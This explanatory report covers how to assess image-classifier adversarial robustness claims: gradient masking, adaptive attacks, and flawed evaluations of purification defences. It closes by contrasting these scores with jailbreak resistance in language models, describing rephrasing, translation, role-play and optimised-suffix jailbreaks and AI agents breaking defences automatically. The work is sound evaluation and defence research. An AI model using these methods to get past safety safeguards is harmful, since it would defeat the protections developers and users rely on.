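With p = 0.737, the margin is 0.9 points on 10,000 pictures, 2.7 points on 1,000, and about 9 points on 100. The leader's score is therefore consistent with a true value of about 72.8% to 74.6% on pictures of the same kind. If a vendor reports 71% on 1,000 pictures, the true score could be anywhere from about 68% to 74%, a range that covers several years of progress on the leaderboard.

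Leads of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, even on the full test set. The top two models on RobustBench are 0.61 points apart, and their order might change on new pictures. The margin of error covers only chance in the selection of test pictures, not the error from a weak attack or the difference between small test photographs and the pictures customers will submit.

### Why the best models are still far from 100%

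The leading model came from an attempt to find out why such a small problem remains unsolved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. With synthetic pictures as good as real ones, their main formula is:

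```
loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E
```

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. Further terms account for the quality of the synthetic images, because low-quality ones raise the loss.

According to the formulas, the previous leading model was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a model less than a third of the size on more data, and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

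The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Human performance is also estimated at about 90%, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This is a long extrapolation for one family of networks and existing training methods, and better methods could change it. But it suggests that a vendor can't get much beyond present scores by spending more on the same approach.

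To investigate the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. The three people scored about 25 points lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

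Of the 2,629 attacked pictures, 727 were invalid because they no longer showed their original class. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified that class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like some other animal. The other invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object.

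Robustness tests assume that a perturbation within the radius leaves the right answer unchanged. At 8/255 on such small pictures, that assumption failed for about 7% of the test set, so a model could get a perfect score only by giving some answers that people would consider wrong. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, which means it still gets about one in five of the remaining pictures wrong under attack.

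There are reasons to treat the corrected figure cautiously. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The team also examined only the pictures that the model got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how well people resist attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues themselves point out. A vendor who quotes a score "with invalid images removed" should also give the ordinary score, because only that score can be compared with the leaderboard.

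### Results since 2024

Newer papers report higher scores than the leaderboard. In Bunzel's 2026 survey, the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 all date from 2024 or earlier. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. They replaced the type of network that had dominated the leaderboard with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and trained it for much longer. The same approach gave 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-10 model beats the RobustBench leader on both measures, though by only 1.3 points in robust accuracy, and RobustBench had not listed it by April 2026.

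Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final stage of the model from Bartoldson's team, the part that turns the network's internal features into a label. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Because the new final stage disrupts gradients, Wang measured robust accuracy with a separate test that combines Auto-PGD attacks on stand-in models with Square Attack, not with standard AutoAttack. The unmodified model also scores slightly higher on this test (74.1%) than on the leaderboard (73.71%), so the 76.4% doesn't belong in the leaderboard ranking.

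To test whether robust classifiers categorize pictures as people do, Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to label them. Seventeen other models from RobustBench agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures were not small alterations of existing photographs, so they fall outside AutoAttack's threat model, and a classifier can score well on AutoAttack yet still give answers that most people would reject.

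## How to check an image-robustness score

A published robust accuracy can mislead a buyer in two ways. It may be inflated because the attack used to measure it was too weak, or it may be sound but apply to a different model, different images or a different kind of attack from those that concern the buyer. A reviewer should check for inflation first, because an inflated score is useless even when it covers the right model, images and kind of attack.

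### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common cause of inflated robustness scores. It makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. PGD and similar attacks use the gradient of the loss to find changes to the image that increase the loss. If the gradient is zero or changes direction at every step, the attack makes no progress, and the tester records the failure as robustness. But an attacker doesn't need the model's gradients. They can query the model and keep whatever changes work, or prepare adversarial examples on a similar model and reuse them, which researchers call a transfer attack.

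The clearest sign of masking is a query-only attack that beats a gradient-based one. An attacker who can see the gradients knows everything that a query-only attacker knows and more, so the gradient-based attack ought to do at least as well. In the 2020 retest by Croce and Hein, it did much worse on classifiers from Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020):

| Attack | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
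|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Figure in the original paper | 31.4% | 52.4% |

A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack on the Pang model would have reported a robustness score of 89.48% for a classifier with no robustness. Square Attack would have given 35.82%, which is still too high but low enough to show that the first score was wrong. On the Xiao model, Square Attack beat all three gradient-based attacks, and FAB failed on every picture.

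Masking also affects how the score changes as the attack gets longer. Normally the score falls over the first steps and then levels off, as it does for the 2017 model from Mądry's team. If it hardly falls between one step and a hundred, the attack probably never worked properly. This happened with the cross-entropy loss on the classifier from Atzmon and colleagues, where Croce and Hein found that almost every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to give ordinary PGD a much more accurate result. A vendor can easily repeat that check.

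Accuracy should also fall to chance or below when the radius is very large. At an l-infinity radius of 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so on CIFAR-10, where the ten labels are equally common, it can get at most 10% right. If a vendor's attack leaves 40% accuracy at that radius, the attack is faulty, and its result at 8/255 is unreliable too.

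Square Attack also exposes the masking that TRADES training can produce by chance. Li and colleagues trained two models with different seeds. Under Square Attack, one scored 24.26%, almost the same as under ten-step PGD, but the other scored 12.15%, less than half its PGD score. The researchers repeated the training ten times at each of several settings and counted a gap of 8 points or more between the two attacks as masking. It appeared in all ten runs at every setting where β, the weight on robustness, was 1, but in at most one run out of ten at any setting where β was 6. So a developer who lowers β to protect clean accuracy also makes an inflated PGD score more likely, at least on CIFAR-100.

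A tester with access to the gradients can also measure how far an attack was from finishing. Li and colleagues use a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which under the l-infinity norm works out as:

```
FOSC = ε · Σ |gᵢ|  −  Σ δᵢ · gᵢ
```

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked picture, and δ is the perturbation that the attack found. The difference is the further rise in loss that the gradient predicts within the radius. It is zero if the attack has moved every pixel value as far as the radius allows in the direction given by the gradient. A large difference means that the attack stopped too early or failed to converge because the loss surface is jagged. However, a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero, so the measure can't detect the kind of masking in the Atzmon model.

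### Adaptive attacks and corrected scores

A model can pass all these checks and still have an inflated score. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned for the particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the results of such attacks. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues (2018) studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and defeated the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen newer defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

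AutoAttack uses the same four attacks on every model, so it isn't adaptive in this sense. That is why RobustBench lists a best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. The largest corrections on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are these:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Original model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to an older model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
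| Neural-ODE block, added to a 2021 model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

In the first three rows, the developers added a component to an adversarially trained model and the AutoAttack score went up. Under a better attack, each modified model scored lower than the original. The advertised gains disappeared, and MeanSparse lost first place as a result. The table doesn't prove that the components did harm, because all these figures are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the originals' scores too.

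It is fairly clear why AutoAttack overrated MeanSparse. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, inserted an operation before each of the network's activation functions. For an internal value a with average μ, the operation is:

```
output = μ   if |a − μ| ≤ T
output = a   otherwise
```

The operation removes small variations around the average, which is meant to leave less room for an attacker. But its output is constant within the threshold T, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would block training, so they add the operation to an already trained model. The zero gradients also hinder gradient-based attacks. Amini and colleagues chose T by searching for the value with the best robustness score, which can favour whichever threshold hinders the attack most.

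The RobustBench correction used Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker uses the real operation in the forward pass but substitutes a smoother one when computing the gradient.

The neural-ODE defence includes a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. A transfer attack lowered its score by using adversarial examples made on the original model without the block. In Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all defence, each layer keeps only its strongest signals, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. One run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered that model's score from the 52.4% reported in the original paper to 7.40%.

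Corrections this large are rare on the leaderboard. Only 16 of its 98 defended models have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy, and for 12 of those the difference is under 0.4 points. This rarity is reassuring about plain adversarial training, but it partly reflects how few people have tried stronger attacks.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to build sets of attacks by repeatedly adding the attack that gained the most successes per extra step. They built one set for each norm, using a single CIFAR-10 model each time. Without further tuning, these sets lowered the best known estimate of robust accuracy for 29 of 45 top RobustBench models. RobustBench attributes none of its current CIFAR-10 corrections at 8/255 to these sets.

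Researchers also have little reason to attack one obscure defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that the field doesn't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so papers tend to break eight or more at a time. If a vendor says that nobody has broken its defence, the reason may be that nobody has tried. The vendor should be able to say who attacked the defence, with what access and for how long.

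### RobustBench's admission rules and warning flags

RobustBench's maintainers keep out the defences that AutoAttack is most likely to misjudge. According to Croce and colleagues, a defence must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the picture are generally not zero.
- It contains no randomness, so the same picture always gets the same output.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

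They explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, except for defences with provable guarantees. A vendor can still run AutoAttack privately on a model that breaks all three rules, so a reviewer should ask about each rule and request an adaptive attack if any answer is unfavourable.

The leaderboard also flags entries whose AutoAttack results may be unreliable. The flag is useful but incomplete. It appears on the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all entries but on neither MeanSparse entry, and the column reads "Unknown" for 31 of the 98 defended models. Uncorrected scores also remain in use. For example, MeanSparse's 75.28% appears in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

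### Purification by diffusion models

Some defences clean each picture before classifying it. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. The method breaks the rule against randomness, and its published scores have been badly inflated.

AutoAttack is a poor test of diffusion-based purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to vanishing or exploding gradients, the large amount of memory needed to compute them, and highly random output. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that PGD, with gradients averaged over many random draws, succeeded more often than AutoAttack. A vendor that quotes AutoAttack instead of PGD for these systems may therefore be quoting the weaker test.

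Even the comparison with a query-only attack can fail when a defense's outputs are random. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the widely tested purifier DiffPure, reports a separate Square Attack test meant to show that gradient masking did not explain its results. DiffPure did better against Square Attack than against AutoAttack. But random outputs also confuse an attack that learns by trial and error, so this result was weaker evidence than it looked.

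Kassis and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), found two faults in earlier evaluations of purification defences. Testers had computed the gradients through the purifier incorrectly and had purified each attacked picture only once. With both faults corrected, robustness collapsed, even for systems that purify a picture several times and take a majority vote.

Testing once flatters a random defence because an attacker can resubmit the same picture. If the system misclassifies it with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

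```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p at 30%, a single trial suggests that the defence usually works, but five tries succeed 83% of the time.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack called DiffBreak, which makes smooth, broad changes that are hard for purifiers to remove. In tests for *TARO* (2026), a paper on a newer purifier, DiffBreak cut the scores of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits changes by how similar the pictures look, not by the usual norms, so these scores are not comparable with a score at 8/255. The new purifier did substantially better, but its developers ran that test themselves, on only 64 pictures in each of three trials.

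Other work suggests that much of purifiers' apparent strength comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that randomness helps these systems evade attacks, and that they cannot remove the perturbation itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often smooths the perturbation.

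### What AI agents can do

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time for each defence, and AI agents are starting to change that. AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can produce pictures that defeat an image defence, given the defence's paper and code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues assembled 51 working implementations of defences from published research and 24 simpler versions from a self-study course.

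In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. The final version, published later that year, reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a combination of agents. Much of the gap between the exercises and the real implementations seems to come from messy research code, since the exercises implement defences from the literature in a tidier form.

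The researchers may have run some defences with poor settings, so they don't treat a successful attack as a definitive break. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, though giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. The agents also used models that are now well behind the best, so 37% is probably too low for current systems. A vendor can now have an agent attack its own defence before a customer or an attacker does. The images from a successful attack prove that the defence can be broken, while a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

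### Whether the score covers the product

A valid score applies to one classifier, one set of images, one norm and one radius. The vendor may be selling a different classifier. RobustBench's maintainers distribute many of the models on its leaderboard, and loading one takes a single line of code. A vendor could adapt the top model to a customer's categories and truthfully say that the product builds on the most robust model on the leaderboard, even though the published score doesn't apply to the adapted model.

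The test pictures should come from the product's use. CIFAR-10, with its tiny photographs and ten labels, is unlike almost any commercial task. A vendor can run AutoAttack on a classifier with the customer's labelled pictures, if it uses enough of them. RobustBench's introductory example runs two of the four attacks on only 50 pictures and gets a robust accuracy of 52%, while the full suite gives the same model 59.53% on the whole test set. Fewer attacks would normally give a higher score, but a sample of 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 14 points.

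Preprocessing is easy to overlook. A product may shrink, crop and compress an uploaded photograph before the classifier receives it, but researchers usually attack the classifier's input directly. These steps may disrupt some perturbations, but they can also prevent a careless tester from computing useful gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that simple filters and JPEG compression leave a picture nearly unchanged, so an attacker can largely ignore them when computing gradients. The vendor should therefore attack the whole system, starting from the file a user uploads.

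Picture size also affects how much change an l2 radius allows per colour value. Croce and Hein tested ImageNet models at an l2 radius of 3, six times the usual 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but a standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values instead of 3,072. If the attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 3 allows about 2.0 brightness steps per value, slightly less than the 2.3 steps on CIFAR-10. An l-infinity radius limits each value separately, so its per-value limit doesn't depend on picture size.

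### Attacks outside the threat model

Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 tests per model. The attacks included changes within the usual norms, spatial distortions and colour changes. Existing defences had made progress on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack.

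This worst case is a harsh standard because one strong attack can determine the result, but an attacker can choose whichever method works best. A vendor might also publish only the norm on which its model does well. A useful disclosure would give a separate score for each kind of change that users could realistically make, and the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them.

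Adversarially trained models can do worse than ordinary ones in everyday bad conditions such as fog. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary classifier and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the types of corruption in the same dataset, but a customer with outdoor cameras would still want to know how a model performs in fog.

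### The price in clean accuracy

Robust models lose clean accuracy on larger photographs too. The 30 ImageNet models in VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison, average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.52 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design, and 17.88 points lower than that of the best ordinary classifier. Across all four categories in VanillaBench, only two robust models have higher clean accuracy than their matched ordinary network, each by 0.4 points or less.

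Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that robust training costs c points of clean accuracy and gives a robust accuracy of r, and that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if the attacked share of all pictures is greater than:

```
c / (c + r)
```

With the ImageNet averages, that is 8.52 / (8.52 + 46.69), or about 15%. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, compared with RobustBench's ordinary classifier, it is only about 1.5%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. A customer may accept thousands of mislabelled holiday photographs to stop one successful fraud, so the vendor should supply both numbers and let the customer decide.

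### Where a sound score is useful

Image moderation is a good fit for this kind of test because someone who wants to publish a banned picture may make small pixel changes to get it past a filter while keeping it recognisable to viewers. A sound score on the platform's own pictures is evidence of how well the filter resists such changes.

Overall robust accuracy combines two kinds of error, so a platform needs to know separately how many banned pictures its image filter still catches under attack and how many harmless ones it blocks when nobody is attacking. The score also leaves out cropping, mirroring, added text and repeated uploads, which are all easier for most users than computing a perturbation.

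A vendor must adapt AutoAttack before using it on a face-matching system, and should explain how, because such a system has no fixed list of labels. It typically turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The AutoAttack result would be relevant to a service that accepts uploaded photographs, because an impostor can edit the file. It would be much less relevant for a camera at a door, where the impostor controls their glasses and make-up but not individual pixels. The result also doesn't cover someone holding up a photograph or a screen.

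### Certified robustness

Certified robustness methods try to prove that no adversarial example exists within the radius around a given picture, rather than searching for one. The share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

One model on RobustBench has both an AutoAttack score (32.64%) and a provable robust accuracy (32.24%). Its true robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 lies between those figures, so no future attack can lower its score below 32.24%. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading model has no comparable guarantee, but a buyer would almost certainly prefer it because its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its AutoAttack score is 73.71%.

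Robust training reduces clean accuracy much less on easy tasks. In Croce and Hein's retest, the most robust classifier of handwritten digits was trained for certification. It had 98.38% clean accuracy, 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a proven minimum of 93.32% under attack.

For larger networks, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how strongly the answers agree. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the guaranteed radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people can't see, and the method takes a lot of computation.

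A certificate also depends on correct software. Talluri describes a project, SoundnessBench, that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A vendor that offers a certificate should therefore name the verification method and software, as well as the norm, the radius and the share of pictures certified.

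## Why an image-robustness score does not measure jailbreak resistance

Suppose the invented vendor ran all four attacks on the full test set, and outside experts tried adaptive attacks but couldn't lower the 71% score. The buyer would then know how often one image classifier gives the right label when an attacker shifts pixel values slightly. But the vendor claimed that an assistant resists jailbreaks, which involves a different system, attacker and kind of failure.

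Two position papers from February 2025 compare the older research on classifiers with the newer research on language models. Rando and colleagues wrote one, and Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) wrote the other, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The two teams worked independently and found much the same differences. The main ones for a buyer are these:

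| | Image robustness under AutoAttack | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs at risk | Any picture | Requests for something harmful |
| What the attacker may change | The colour values of a given picture | Anything in the messages, including their wording, length and number |
| How testers measure the change | A norm with a fixed radius | No agreed measure, and usually no limit |
| What counts as failure | Any label except the right one | A reply that the developer meant the model to refuse |
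| Who decides | A program that compares two labels | A person or another model |
| How many tries | At most 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries per picture | As many as the attacker's time, money and accounts allow |
| What is under attack | One classifier with fixed weights | Usually a whole product, which the provider may change at any time |

Defending against jailbreaks is easier in one respect, because a narrower range of inputs is at risk. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier mislabel almost any picture, however innocent, but a jailbreak starts from a request for objectionable content, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out. A safeguard that acts only on objectionable requests need not make ordinary answers worse, whereas robust training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

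### A stable label or a safe reply

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals. Adversarial training of a classifier aims at label invariance, which means that the label stays the same when the input changes slightly. Safety training of a language model aims at output safety, which means that the model produces no harmful content, whatever the prompt. In symbols:

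```
label invariance:   f(x + δ) = y        for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
output safety:      h(reply to x) = 0   for every prompt x
```

In the first line, f(x) is the classifier's label for picture x, and y is the correct label. In the second, x is a prompt, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Label invariance concerns a small region around each test picture, whereas output safety covers every prompt anyone could write, with no starting input or radius to limit it.

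Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed a radius, a limit on how much an attack can change a picture, because too large a change would alter the correct label. But harmful instructions are harmful whichever prompt produced them, so a limit on changes to the prompt would not serve that purpose.

A chat model that gives the same dangerous answer to a request and to every slight variation of it is stable but unsafe. A model whose replies change with every comma is still safe if all of them are harmless. So even measuring the assistant's own stability would not show whether the vendor's claim is true, and the 71% measures the stability of a different model.

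Output safety also has to be measured alongside usefulness, just as robust accuracy has to be measured alongside clean accuracy, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. Usefulness is harder to measure for a chat model than for a classifier, because people use chat models for an open-ended range of tasks that no single test set covers.

An image classifier's AutoAttack score is not evidence for or against the jailbreak resistance of the same company's text-only assistant, because the two systems may have nothing in common. The assistant could resist jailbreaks very well even if the classifier scored zero. Researchers defend small-change tests such as AutoAttack as a necessary condition for robustness in classifiers, but that argument works only within one model, so a vendor cannot use it to connect the classifier's score to the assistant.

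### Distance between texts

A radius works badly for text. The questions "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "My rug has a claret stain, what will shift it?" ask for nearly the same thing but share almost no words. A tester computes a norm by subtracting one list of numbers from another, which is impossible if the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, allows different lengths but puts these two questions far apart.

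A small radius for text would exclude most rewordings of a request but include some changes of meaning. For example, "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers. Bartoldson's team found that a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 let attacks spoil about 7% of the pictures, and no radius seems likely to work even that well for text. Schwinn and colleagues mention early attempts at other limits, such as requiring the attacker's text to read naturally, but none has become a standard.

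These distant rewordings are a practical problem. Hu and colleagues observe that a model may refuse a request with a computer-optimised string attached, yet comply when someone rephrases or translates the same request. They describe the rephrased and translated prompts as valid, natural inputs rather than perturbations in the traditional sense.

They distinguish two sources of error in adversarial training. One comes from searching too weakly for the worst perturbation near each training example, and stronger attacks during training reduce it. The other comes from training examples that don't cover the ways people write, and searching harder near those examples won't fix it. A developer could solve the inner problem of the min-max objective perfectly, and a plain rewording could still jailbreak the model.

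Hu and colleagues also expect these natural prompts to work on many models, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A string optimised against one model often fails on others. A vendor that tests only with optimised strings may therefore miss the prompts that ordinary users are most likely to find or copy.

### The size of the search

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe a common way to attack a language model automatically. The attacker adds a fixed number of tokens to a request and may choose them freely. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible strings is:

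```
128,000^20 ≈ 1.4 × 10^102
```

A program that tried a billion strings a second would need more than 10⁸⁵ years to try them all.

The number of possible inputs alone doesn't make text harder to search than pictures. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which gives as many as 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of one picture. PGD can still search them effectively because colour values are nearly continuous, so the gradient can guide changes to all 3,072 at once.

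There is no continuous path from one token to another. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated words, with nothing in between. A program can compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but following it usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token, so there is no text to send. Some attacks use the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to swap. Rando and colleagues call this kind of search extremely inefficient and close to random. Xhonneux and colleagues say that one leading method needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce a single attack.

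This difficulty doesn't protect the model much, because an attacker needs only one string that works and can also write a prompt by hand. But it does make automated tests unreliable, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They gave two automated attacks up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, produce toxic words. The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time, which a vendor could have reported as 92% robustness.

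To find out whether the model was strong or the attacks were weak, the team built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find strings that made GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack, produce a particular unlikely token. They then tested whether the attacks could find any string with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks usually failed even when a solution existed, so their failure on Vicuna was very weak evidence of robustness.

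Automated attacks have improved since then, but jailbreak tests are still harder to check than image tests. Schwinn and colleagues note that the large-radius check, which exposes faulty image tests, doesn't work for jailbreak tests, because in 2025 even unlimited attacks couldn't break chat models without considerable human effort. If a vendor's automated test finds no jailbreaks, a buyer can't tell from that result alone whether the safeguards are good or the test is poor.

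### Why AutoAttack cannot run on a chat model

The AutoAttack software from Croce and Hein needs five things:

- pictures, as numbers between 0 and 1
- the right label for each picture
- a function that returns the classifier's logits, its score for every label
- a norm
- a radius

A chat model takes text, which has no pixel brightness values to change, and a request such as "Help me write to my landlord" has no correct label.

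Treating a chat model as a classifier would not measure its jailbreak resistance, even though the model does produce logits. Each time it chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which a tester could treat as 128,000 labels. But there is seldom one right next token, so an attack that harmlessly changed the first word of a reply from "Certainly" to "Sure" would count as a success. A harmful reply can run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own set of logits, and the harm lies in their combined meaning. Square Attack doesn't help either, because it works by recolouring patches of an image.

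A text filter that sorts messages into harmful and harmless is a better candidate, because it is a classifier with fixed labels. Its input is still text, so the problem of the norm remains. It also has too few labels. The strongest attack in the suite uses the targeted DLR loss, which Croce and Hein define as:

```
targeted DLR = − ( z_right − z_target ) / ( z_1st − (z_3rd + z_4th) / 2 )
```

Here z_target is the logit of the wrong label the attack aims for, and the denominator uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. A filter with two labels has no third or fourth logit. Substituting the second-highest logit for both doesn't work, because the numerator and denominator are then equal for every correctly classified input. The loss on those inputs is always −1 and its gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to move in.

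This problem also affects image filters that only choose between "allowed" and "banned". A vendor can still test such a filter properly by replacing that loss, but must disclose the change. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the software for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. A buyer can ask whether these checks produced any warnings during the vendor's run.

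An "AutoAttack score" for an assistant must therefore mean one of two things. It may describe some other component, such as a filter for uploaded pictures, in which case the vendor should name the component and claim nothing more. Or the vendor may have modified the test, for instance to perturb the embeddings inside the language model. The name "AutoAttack" then explains very little, and the vendor needs to specify:

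- what the labels were, and where their scores came from
- what the attacker could change, under which norm and radius
- which of the four attacks the test kept, and what replaced the others
- whether a user of the finished product could make the same changes

A customer who types into a chat window can't adjust embeddings directly, so a test that adjusts them is useful to the developer but doesn't simulate a real user.

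The vendor can't avoid this work by citing an established equivalent of AutoAttack for chat models. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that AutoAttack largely solved reliable testing for image classifiers, but that nothing comparable yet exists for jailbreaks. A standard attack would have to work with black-box access, apply to any combination of safeguards and run efficiently, and no earlier method did all three. The paper offers its own method only as a step towards such a standard.

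### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that work on language models has made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warn that another decade of research may bring little real progress. They base this warning on the image problem, which is tiny and precisely stated but still unsolved after ten years.

Besides lacking a radius, jailbreak research has no agreed definition of a successful attack. For example, researchers have no common rule for whether it counts as a jailbreak when a model repeats a harmful passage that the user pasted in, even though the user gains nothing. They also disagree about what the attacker may do. Some count downloading a model's weights and then retraining the model or removing parts of it as an attack. Allowing this in a test of an image classifier would make the test pointless, since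 anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

Automated attacks on image classifiers consistently found more damaging inputs than people did, but in early 2025 people were still better than programs at attacking chat models. Many successful jailbreaks rely on persuasion, role-play or long conversations, which are hard to turn into a quantity that a program can maximise. This makes defence harder too, because a developer can't train against the strongest attacks if no program can generate them. Developers instead train on known attacks, perturb the model's internal numbers during training, add filters or randomly alter the input. Rando and colleagues point out that none of these methods allows a formal analysis of how secure the result is, and that the original tests of several such defences overstated their robustness.

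Jailbreak resistance is hard to evaluate because judges make mistakes and products change without notice. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers found that attacks built on open models also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Some of these proprietary models later withstood the attacks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had made them more robust in general or had only blocked those particular attacks.

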